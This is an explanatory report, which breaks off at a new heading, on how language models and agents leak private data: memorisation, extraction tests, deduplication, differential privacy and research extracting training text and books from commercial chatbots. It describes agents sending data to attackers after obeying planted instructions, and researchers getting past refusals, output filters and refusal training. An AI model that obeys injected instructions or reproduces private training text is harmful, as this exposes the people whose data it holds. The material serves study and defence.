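# Quiet data leakage through deployed language models and agents

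## What is a quiet data leak, and who could notice one?

A quiet data leak is a disclosure of private or confidential data that gives the person or organisation concerned no sign that it happened. Such leaks are older than computers. A clerk could copy the papers in a folder and put it back without anyone finding out. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have added new ways for data to leak. They take in large amounts of text, some of it private, at several points, and they produce output for people who may have no right to see the private material. The data can concern a person (a diagnosis, a home address) or belong to an organisation (source code, a password, next quarter's accounts).

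Whether a leak is quiet depends on the observer and the time. A hospital may know of a disclosure that its patients never hear about, and a leak can go unnoticed for a year before the data appear somewhere. A signal is anything observable from which someone could learn that a leak has occurred.

### Where a language model meets private data

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. During training, the developer's software runs the model on an enormous body of text, the training data, and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the text. Much of this text comes from the public web, which includes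 phone numbers and old forum posts as well as encyclopaedia articles. The training data can therefore contain private information about people who have never used a chatbot. Nobody can search the weights for a name as they would search a folder, so it is hard to check what information from the training data remains in them.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Whatever it needs for a task reaches it in the prompt, which is everything a user or program sends to the model in one request, including attached files. Besides the user's latest message, the prompt usually contains standing instructions from whoever built the chatbot. It typically also includes the earlier part of the conversation, because the model itself keeps nothing between requests. Someone who attaches a contract to the first message may therefore send it again with the fifth. Most commercial chatbots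 send all of this to the computers of the provider, the company that runs the model. An organisation can avoid that by running a downloadable model on its own machines, though the text may then remain in its own logs.

Retrieval adds material that the user never typed. Suppose a law firm has a chatbot that answers questions about its cases. When a lawyer asks about a deadline, a search program copies passages that seem relevant from the firm's documents into the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. A one-line question can therefore send several pages of a client's file to the model's provider. If the search program ignores the firm's rules on who may open which file, it can also show one client's papers to a lawyer who works for the other side.

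An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read files, search, send messages or run programs. The model still only produces text, but some of that text is a request to use a tool. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the next prompt, and the model continues, perhaps with another request. If the law firm asks an agent to arrange a meeting, the agent might read the client's email, look up a hotel on the web and write to the other party. Private data come in when the agent reads the email and could go out at either of the later steps, since a search query or a web address can contain a client's name, as a message can. Security specialists use the word exfiltration for sending data out of the place where it belongs to someone not entitled to it. A chatbot without tools mostly answers the person who asked, whereas an agent can send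 its output to somebody else, and the person who set the task may not be watching.

### Why nobody misses a copy

Someone who steals data usually copies it and leaves the original in place, intact and still in use, so a check for missing data would find nothing wrong. The copying may leave a trace, such as a log entry showing that a certain account opened a certain file, but authorized users produce the same entry all day long.

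Language models make a leak even harder to notice. A model can summarise a document, translate it or answer a question from it, and the output may reveal the secret without repeating a sentence of the original. A search for the original's wording would then find nothing. The traffic also looks normal, because a company that pays for a chatbot expects its staff to send it text for hours each day.

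The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 differs from a quiet data leak because months of mostly unseen intrusion ended with missing money. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the company's incident report, traces the intrusion to June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance caught that infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom. In September they got malware onto a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. Press accounts of the report mention no alarm over either step. Nine days later 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, left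 five wallets within four minutes, and the losses grew to about $6.3 billion. Binance halted withdrawals after an alert about unusually large transfers, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, which does not name the source of the alert. Outsiders could also see the transfers, which were recorded on public ledgers. The monitoring firm Blockaid, whose review appears in Chinese in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), says its own product raised an alarm less than two minutes after about $2.5 billion was swept from a single wallet. But outside monitoring has limits. Blockaid concluded that a wallet's private key had leaked, whereas Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence of that. The AI tool helped with only one stage of the attack, and Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's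 *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that none of the other steps needed a model. By 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been within reach of a freeze or an interception, but a copied document cannot be recovered in these ways.

### Who is in a position to notice

The person whom the data describe has the most to lose from a leak and is usually the least able to notice it. A patient cannot inspect the hospital's logs and may not know that the hospital uses a language model. If the leak comes from training data, the patient may not know which company collected the text. The patient might notice a consequence, such as a call from someone who knows about an operation, but the caller could have got that information from the hospital, the insurer, a pharmacy or a relative.

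The organisation that held the data can see more. It controls its computers and work accounts, and it can record which files an agent opens and which addresses its network contacts. It cannot see what happens to the data after they leave for the provider, and it may see nothing when an employee types a client's details into a private phone. Finding out then depends largely on whether the employee reports it. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that a fake job interview gives its victim a reason to stay silent, because a report to the employer would reveal the job hunt. (Segal had no information on whether this happened at Binance.) Segal proposed that employers promise in advance not to punish people who come forward. The same reasoning seems to apply to someone who has pasted a confidential file into a chatbot against the rules, since the only witness would risk getting into trouble by reporting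 it.

The AI provider handles both the prompt and the answer, so in principle it can spot things that neither the user nor the employer sees, such as one account making thousands of odd requests. But it often cannot tell whose data it is looking at. A page of financial figures might come from a published annual report or a confidential draft, and the text alone may not show which. A provider that keeps prompts only briefly, or bars its staff from reading them, protects its customers' privacy but is less able to investigate later.

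Outsiders can also notice a leak. They include researchers who test a public model, journalists, monitoring firms, and strangers who get somebody else's details in an answer. An outsider may be the first to know, and then has to work out whom to tell. The recipient of stolen data is also an outsider, and is the only one who knows for certain that the theft worked, but has a strong reason to keep it secret.

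### What they could notice

Signals come in four kinds, which differ in who can see them and in how they fail.

| Signal | Example | Who is placed to see it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A record in a log | An entry for a file that an agent opened, followed by one for a message to an unknown address | Whoever runs the system that keeps the log | Nobody reads the log, or its owner deletes it before anyone asks |
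| An alarm | A warning that a customer list is on its way out of the company | The organisation's security staff, or the provider's | The software has no rule for this kind of leak, or raises so many false alarms that staff ignore it |
| A visible consequence | Missing money, a hijacked account, a rival who knows the price of a bid | The person or organisation harmed | It comes late or never, and may have another cause |
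| The data turning up elsewhere | A confidential paragraph in a chatbot's answer to a stranger, or records for sale | Often an outsider | The finder does not recognise the data, or cannot tell how they got out |

An alarm and a log can be based on the same event, but an alarm alerts someone, while a log helps only if someone already has a question and checks it. An organisation can therefore hold complete evidence of a leak for months without knowing about it. Visible consequences and reappearing data do get attention, but they come after the disclosure and tend not to show which of several possible routes the data took.

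Leaks that produce no signal do not get into the news or the statistics. The known cases are mostly leaks that eventually became noticeable and leaks that researchers caused on purpose, so their number is a poor guide to how many quiet leaks have occurred.

### Vulnerability, demonstration, exposure, misuse

News reports use the word "leak" for at least four different things. The law firm can serve for all of them.

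A vulnerability is a weakness that would let data out if someone exploited it. For instance, the firm's agent might be able to send email to any address without asking a lawyer first. The existence of a vulnerability does not show that anyone has exploited it, and many vulnerabilities become public only after the software maker has fixed them.

In a demonstration, researchers exploit the weakness and show that data do come out. They normally use their own accounts or invented files, so they show only that the leak is possible with the model, tools and settings they describe. This does not establish that it would work at the law firm, or that it has already happened there. Research on text memorized from training is a partial exception, because the text extracted from a public model may include real people's details, in which case the demonstration is itself a small disclosure.

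Exposure means that outsiders could have accessed the data. Suppose the firm stores transcripts of its chatbot's conversations on a server and forgets to set a password, leaving ten thousand transcripts open for a month. Perhaps no outsider read any of them. Ten thousand is an upper limit on how many transcripts outsiders read through that gap, though headlines tend to treat it as the number of victims. An employee can also expose data without any software flaw, through a wrong setting or a careless paste.

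Confirmed misuse requires evidence that someone not entitled to the data obtained it by this route and used it. This is by far the hardest of the four to establish. A company that finds a gap often announces that it has "no evidence of misuse". How reassuring this is depends on how likely the company was to detect any misuse.

A small calculation makes the point. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that misuse took place, and *d* the chance that misuse, if it took place, would have produced a signal that someone noticed. Leave false alarms aside. If no signal has appeared, the chance that misuse took place all the same is

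*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The 10% used here for *p* is only illustrative. If the company keeps good logs and reads them, so that *d* is 90%, silence lowers the chance of misuse to about 1%. If *d* is 5%, silence lowers it only to about 9.5%, so the company has learned almost nothing, though it could truthfully publish the same statement as a company with good logs.

### Three routes

*d* is likely to vary with how the data get out, and language models offer three main routes. A model can retain private text from its training data in its weights (memorisation), and a stranger may later get the model to repeat it. Employees voluntarily give confidential material to chatbots, sometimes through AI tools or personal accounts that they use for work without their employer's approval (shadow AI). And an agent can send data to an attacker because it obeys instructions that the attacker planted in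 a web page, email or file (indirect prompt injection).

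## How does private text end up inside a model?

Passages get into a model's weights as a side effect of training it to predict the next token. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Most of these adjustments help with many texts at once. Thousands of documents contain a phrase like "the patient was admitted to", and they shift the weights in roughly the same direction, so the model improves at medical English in general. But nothing else in the corpus helps to predict the phone number that follows one particular patient's name, so training can reduce the penalty there only by making the model favour those digits after those words.

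Memorisation is the storing of particular training text in a model's weights, so that the model gives that text an unusually high probability. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so small differences compound quickly. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99 will produce the whole passage about 60% of the time, but at 0.5 per token it will do so less than once in a quadrillion tries. Extraction means getting a model to output memorised training text, word for word or nearly so.

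Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, investigated where a model stores the text it memorizes. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on random 100-bit strings, then on a new set of strings until the models had lost the first set. When they restored only the old feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, some recall of the first set returned. The models therefore seem to store the strings largely in those layers.

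Later training can also overwrite a passage. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied this in Pythia, a family of models with public training data and public intermediate versions. They compared memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data with those that occur five times or fewer. Training on other text kept weakening the memorisation of the frequent passages, and further copies restored it. The rare passages were mostly unaffected, because the updates from other text barely changed the predictions they depended on. The study used only 32 passages per group, so the details may not hold up, but this would explain how a text can stay in the weights after appearing only a few times in training.

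### Repetition, size and context

Repetition has the best-documented effect. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models write freely and counted how often training text came out. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data came out about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Private text can easily occur many times, for instance when a phone number is at the foot of every message in an email archive or dozens of sites have copied an old news story. Developers also often run a model over the same data several times (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026), and the first few extra passes can be nearly as useful as new text, according to earlier work summarised in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). In one of the models that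 Kandpal and colleagues tested, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the amount of regenerated training text.

Those results come mostly from text that happened to be in the corpus, and often-copied text may also be easier to learn for other reasons. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by inserting passages, including made-up biographies and real court cases, and randomly choosing how many copies of each to include, from none to 256. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. Models trained on the passages only in the first quarter of training had lost them by the end, while those trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than usual. A developer that knows which sources are sensitive could therefore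 reduce memorization by putting them first.

Larger models memorise more. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages they could extract by 19 percentage points, in a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. One reason is that larger models can store more. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that small models can store about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). Nguyen and colleagues found only 0.5 to 1 bit with a different set-up, but also found that capacity grows in proportion to size. If the higher figure held for a model with eight billion parameters, the model could store less than four gigabytes, while a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up tens of terabytes.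 A model therefore cannot keep all its training text, and most private text in a large corpus probably leaves no recoverable copy.

It is less clear whether larger models also memorise faster. They did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, where the largest one-layer models, after training on other strings, learned some new ones after seeing them once. Wei and colleagues likewise needed fewer copies in the training data to detect memorisation in their larger models. Eichin and colleagues did not find that larger Pythia models memorise faster, though they agree that larger models forget less. The distinction matters little for privacy, because larger models retain more text at the end of training either way.

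The third influence is the prompt. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their test passages from a model with six billion parameters when they supplied 50 tokens of the preceding text, and 65% when they supplied 450. More of the original text narrows down which document the model should continue. The need for this text protects people to some extent, because a stranger seldom has what precedes the secret. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern with their biographies. Their 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus supplied a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy after 16 copies when they gave it nearly all of the person's other details, but accuracy fell sharply when they gave only the name. The people most able to extract a private fact are therefore often those who already know a lot about the person, such as a former colleague or a relative.

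### Why not train a model that doesn't memorise?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that for some kinds of data, a model that learns general patterns without memorising particular examples must be less accurate. The argument concerns programs that sort examples into classes, such as photographs of birds by species. Such data consist of a few common subgroups and many rare ones, and in a training set of *n* examples, some subgroups appear exactly once. That single example may belong to a subgroup that makes up about one in *n* of all cases, in which case similar examples will probably appear later and memorising it will help classify them. Or it may be an outlier that will never recur. The program can't tell which from one example. If it ignores all such examples, it will misclassify later cases that resemble the useful ones, so to come close to the best possible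 accuracy it has to memorise the outliers too.

Feldman measures memorisation by comparing two training runs. For an example *i* with the correct label *y*, the measure is

Pr(the model answers *y* after training on all the data) − Pr(the model answers *y* after training on all the data except *i*).

A memorisation value near 1 means that the model gets an example right only because it saw that example in training. In a numerical illustration with 50,000 examples and the kind of long tail found in word frequencies, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A model that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%. The extra errors fall mainly on rare subgroups, so limiting memorisation can make a model worse for the people it has least data about.

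It is unclear how far Feldman's theorem applies to chatbots. The theorem is about labels, and a model could learn from a single case report that a rare disease responds to a certain drug without memorising the patient's name. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also calls it unclear whether results of this kind extend to more typical datasets. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. The theorem makes it unlikely that developers can eliminate memorisation without making models less accurate, though it does not show that a model must memorise any particular phone number.

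### The standard test

Researchers usually test what a model has memorised by using text they know was in its training data. They prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Carlini and colleagues varied the prompt length but always asked for 50 tokens of output, about 25 words. Testers normally have the model choose the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, so that the same prompt always gives the same output and each passage either passes or fails.

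Carlini and colleagues used this method to estimate that GPT-J, a public model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Earlier work on GPT-2, which did not start from the training text, had found only about 600 memorised passages from a 40-gigabyte corpus. The gap shows how much memorised text people can miss if they don't already have the original. Someone worried about an old forum post could run the test on it, but failing to recover the post would not prove that the model hasn't memorised it, since a longer prompt might still produce it.

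Public chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random instead of always taking the most likely one, as greedy decoding does, so they may sometimes output a passage that greedy decoding fails to reproduce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model's first choice matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct next token ranked second, so greedy decoding diverged from the original. Random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

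They therefore replace pass or fail with a probability. Let *q* be the chance that one try produces the passage. One try fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a model has a probability *q* = 0.001 of producing a passage on each try, the chance that it produces the passage at least once in *n* = 1,000 tries is about 63%. About 3,000 tries raise that chance to 95%. Testers can calculate *q* without making these tries by running the model once over the known passage and multiplying the token probabilities.

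A service that answers many queries can leak a memorised passage even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets a billion requests a day, that one in a million contains the words that lead up to a memorised passage, and that the model then produces the passage with probability *q* = 0.001. That makes 1,000 tries a day, which gives a 63% chance that somebody receives the passage on any given day and a 99.9% chance over a week. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could limit the number of queries. A limit per account would hold back a single determined attacker, but it would not affect a thousand users who each ask once. A user who receives the passage may well think the model made it up.

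Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's correspondence. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but with enough random tries the figure levelled off at 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the two figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy test can also overstate what an attacker with only a few tries would probably extract. With the smaller model, it took more than 17 tries before 1.3% of the passages had an even chance of appearing.

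Exact matching also misses near-verbatim copies. A medical letter reproduced with one comma out of place doesn't count as a match, even though it reveals the same private information. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of outputs within a set number of token changes from the original. A reliable estimate from sampling can take about 100,000 tries per passage. Their method follows only the most probable continuations and gives a minimum figure for the risk, using roughly as much computation as 20 tries. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of about 14%, and including two slightly altered versions brought the total to at least 36%. Among Wikipedia passages tested on OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the share that counted as extractable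 rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages went from no measurable risk to more than 85%. The harm from a near match depends on the secret, since a diagnosis can still be clear with one word changed but a bank account number with one wrong digit is useless.

### When a match is not memorisation

The corrections so far have mostly raised estimates of memorisation, but a model can also reproduce training text without having memorised it. The text may be predictable, like the next number in a series, or it may already be in the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate the second case in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* by asking a model to repeat passages supplied to it. The model copied training text and other text equally well, so its success with the training text was no evidence of memorisation.

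In a matched comparison, the tester runs the same procedure on similar text that cannot have been in the training data. Carlini and colleagues did this informally. GPT-2, which had trained on different data, completed about 6% of their test passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. Cooper and colleagues turn the idea into a rule for single passages. The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, then ranks the comparison passages by the probability the model gives each. With 999 comparison passages and a 1% rate, the tenth-highest probability becomes the threshold, and a training passage counts as memorised only if its probability is higher.

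False positives matter much more when the extracted text is short. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When they asked for only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate was not evidence of memorisation. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the second figure turned out to be text that had been in the training data.

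Many of the most sensitive pieces of private data are short, so a model may produce them without having memorised them. If a chatbot gives someone's correct work email address, it may have memorised the address or worked it out from the person's name and the employer's usual pattern. The person could be equally unhappy in both cases, but removing the address from the training data would help only in the first. Comparing texts from before and after the cut-off is also reliable only when the texts are closely matched. Later texts often quote older ones, and some kinds of writing have no close equivalent. A passage that falls below the threshold may still be in the weights.

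The stricter test counts more text as memorised than anyone could extract. A model is so unlikely to produce ordinary unseen prose word for word that, for whole books, the threshold can be a probability of 10⁻²¹ or less. A passage just above that level counts as memorised, but an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for passages that pass the comparison and can also be extracted in a realistic number of tries. In their analysis of *The Da Vinci Code* with one large open model, 68.5% of the book counted as memorised, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word within 100,000 tries per passage.

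### Removing duplicates

Because repetition causes so much of the memorization, the obvious remedy is to delete the copies before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) built two tools for this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. One alphabetically sorts the text that follows every possible starting point in the corpus, which puts identical passages next to each other, and removes repeats of at least 50 tokens. The other compares whole documents by their overlapping five-token sequences and catches pages that differ only in a name or a date. The researchers found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus that its makers had already cleaned.

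Models trained on the deduplicated data emitted memorised text about a tenth as often, with no loss of quality, and training took less compute because the corpora shrank by up to 19%. Kandpal and colleagues counted longer sequences in two of the same models and found a roughly 20-fold drop. The main difficulty is finding near-duplicates. *FOLD* (2026) notes that this is hard at scale, particularly in a growing corpus, because each new document has to be checked against all the earlier ones.

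Deduplication leaves behind text that occurs only once or a few times, and text whose copies the software does not recognise as copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with ten copies of a planted passage, scored by how well a test could tell planted passages from unseen ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Ten identical copies scored 0.90. With four tokens changed in each copy, the score was still 0.87, and changes that small were enough for the copies to survive even strict removal of repeated stretches. Wei and colleagues inserted only paraphrases of their biographies, and the models could still supply the personal details. Deduplication therefore mostly fails to remove a fact that many people have written about in their own words.

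### Differential privacy

The other measure limits what any single piece of text can do to the model. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, which has to involve some randomness. Let *M* be the procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. In the standard definition, which *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

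Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · Pr(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the model could learn nothing from the record. With ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4. Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping how far each example can shift the weights at each step and then adding random noise to the combined shift.

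In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a one-billion-parameter Google model trained entirely in this way, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They ran the 50-token test on about a million samples of its training data and detected no memorisation, even when they allowed the output to differ from the original text by up to 10%. All the other Gemma models in their comparison showed some memorisation.

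The noise substantially reduced VaultGemma's performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, scored 39.8. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, which may account for part of the gap. Sinha and colleagues liken VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Because of the noise, they also had to average over very large batches, about 518,000 sequences per weight update.

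The guarantee covers individual records rather than people. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and copies count separately. Some documents could enter its training mixture up to seven times. By the usual rule for groups of records, seven copies multiply ε by seven, so the bound becomes e^14, or about 1.2 million, which rules out very little. The good test result suggests that protection is better in practice than this worst case, but someone whose address appears on hundreds of pages could not rely on the guarantee. Removing duplicates first would help, so the two measures work best together.

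Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private training also makes a model's writing less accurate. They gave an existing model extra training on Wikipedia articles, including some on AI topics it had never seen, and asked it to write articles on those topics. On average, 37.7% of its factual claims were correct after ordinary training, compared with 31.6% after private training with ε = 8. The privately trained models filled gaps in what they had learned with false statements. They learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data. That fits Feldman's argument, since the noise that hides a patient's phone number also hides a useful fact that appears in only one article.

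## What has been extracted from models in public use?

The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their training data secret and train the chatbots to refuse some requests. Extracting that data is therefore harder, and harder to prove, than it is with research models whose training data is public, but researchers have done it several times.

### Names and phone numbers

The early work on GPT-2, an OpenAI model, is now mostly of historical interest. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues selected 1,800 samples of the model's output that looked memorised. OpenAI checked them against the training data and confirmed 604. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. One sample gave the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training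 document. The model also reproduced some text that had since disappeared from the web. GPT-2 sometimes combined unrelated fragments of text. One output described a real murder but named the victim of a different crime as the killer.

Even the random strings that the researchers traced to a single document each occurred at least ten times within it. In a test with web links, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred 33 times or more, but none of the three listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer.

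Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, bypassed the safeguards of the model then used in ChatGPT. For $200 in usage fees, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct pieces of training text. They confirmed these by searching nine terabytes of public web text for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The extracted text included personal details of dozens of people, such as an email signature with contact information. Of 15,000 outputs they examined for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised ones. That rate applies only to a model under attack. When the safeguards worked, 0.02% of the tokens the model produced belonged to a copied passage.

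The researchers found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days before they published. In early August, several other people independently came across the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it, but they did not realise that the strange output was training data. OpenAI had both the training data and the outputs and could have compared them, but the people whose details came out had no way to see the leak.

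A routine test of ChatGPT alone might have led OpenAI to conclude that the model had memorised very little. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already produced under attack and prompted it with the text leading up to the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages, while a closely related model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%.

In a later version of this research, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT. They did this by undoing the models' alignment, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Cooper (2026), a co-author of that paper, writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*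 that the recovered text included pieces of *New York Times* articles. Cooper also points out that the experiment with the articles altered the model, so it was no longer the one the public used. The result is therefore good evidence of what the weights contained, but weaker evidence of what a customer might have received.

### Whole books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four models as their providers served them. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic), GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and Grok 3 (xAI) between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States. The researchers mostly picked books that an open model had memorised heavily, so the results do not describe a typical book.

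Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the number of matched words divided by the number of words in the book. A program finds stretches of output that are identical to the book and in the same order, then joins those with only a few differing words between them. To exclude coincidences, it discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. As a control, the researchers tried to extract a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and failed with every model.

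These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching passage | Cost of the main stage | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Refused at first, until the researchers circumvented this |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No refusal, though a filter had interrupted earlier trials |
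| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | None encountered for this book |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Refused at first, and again after the first chapter |

The table shouldn't be read as a ranking, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most. GPT-4.1's low figure partly reflects its refusals, since a more persistent version of the test extracted more text. The results do show that the providers' defences differed in kind, as two of the models refused to start and the other two complied.

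Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and at least 32% of three more books. Most combinations of book and model gave 10% or less, and the attempt on *The Duchess War* failed with all four models. Even a small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text, though. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and leaking that much of someone's medical file would be serious.

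The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's own chat interface, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the period ended on 9 December. The providers could in principle have noticed earlier, because a run often took hundreds of requests about the same book, and one against Claude took 1,000. A book's author had no way to notice, because the text went only to the people running the test.

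Newer models have since replaced all four as their makers' top models. No comparable test of the newer models appears to be public, so whether they would leak less is unknown. A provider's own low score on the standard test would not answer this if the provider tested only the finished chatbot, given what happened with ChatGPT in 2023.

### Blocking text on the way out

A provider that leaves memorised text in a model's weights can try to keep it from users with an output filter, a program that withholds answers matching protected text. In early trials, Gemini's filter returned empty answers with a link to Google's documentation on the recitation of copyrighted material, but Ahmed and colleagues then found a way past it. Filters still make some difference. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of its lower results for Gemini to filters.

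Filters of this kind suit novels better than private data. A company can compare answers with a list of well-known books, but it can't list every private letter that may have got into the training data. It could block anything that looks like a phone number, but that would also block public numbers, such as a pizza shop's. A filter can also log each blocked answer, and a customer with hundreds of them is worth investigating.

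Refusal training does not remove the text either. Liu and colleagues compared two public versions of one large Llama model. The version without chatbot training reproduced a lot of text from books, while the finished chatbot reproduced very little. After they used further training to circumvent the chatbot's safeguard, most of the text came back. The same approach worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, producing individual verbatim passages of more than 460 words.

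The paper's headline claim, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is in dispute. Cooper accepts the long passages as real extraction but rejects the percentages, because they include matches as short as five consecutive words, while the usual minimum is about 37. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which may have supplied some of the matching words. The paper lacks a matched comparison with books published after the models' training. Liu and colleagues describe extra training on computer-written stories as having little effect, but GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after that training.

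Much of Liu and colleagues' breakdown by length supports the objection. In tests on authors who were not in the extra training data, 76.6% of the counted words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of more than 50. However, with GPT-4o, passages of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. The finding that some books are extensively memorised therefore holds under a stricter standard, but the general percentages probably do not.

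### From a famous novel to a private record

The book experiments establish that commercial models can memorise long texts almost word for word and that safeguards sometimes fail to stop the models from reproducing them. Both findings would apply to a private document if a model had memorised it equally well, but that assumption is doubtful. A bestseller is in several of the common training collections, and many other pages quote it. A letter that someone once posted on a forum may occur only once, which makes extraction far less likely. The likelihood of extracting a work address that appears on hundreds of pages is somewhere in between.

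Researchers can confirm an extraction only by comparing it with the original. They can buy a novel, but they can confirm a stranger's address only if it appears somewhere they can search. Nasr and colleagues checked 494 of ChatGPT's outputs by hand and found 150 on the web, but only 70 in their nine-terabyte collection. Text that was never online, or was taken down before the search, would have counted as not memorised. These methods are therefore most likely to miss the least public data, so the lack of confirmed one-off private records is only partly reassuring.

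### Models trained on small confidential datasets

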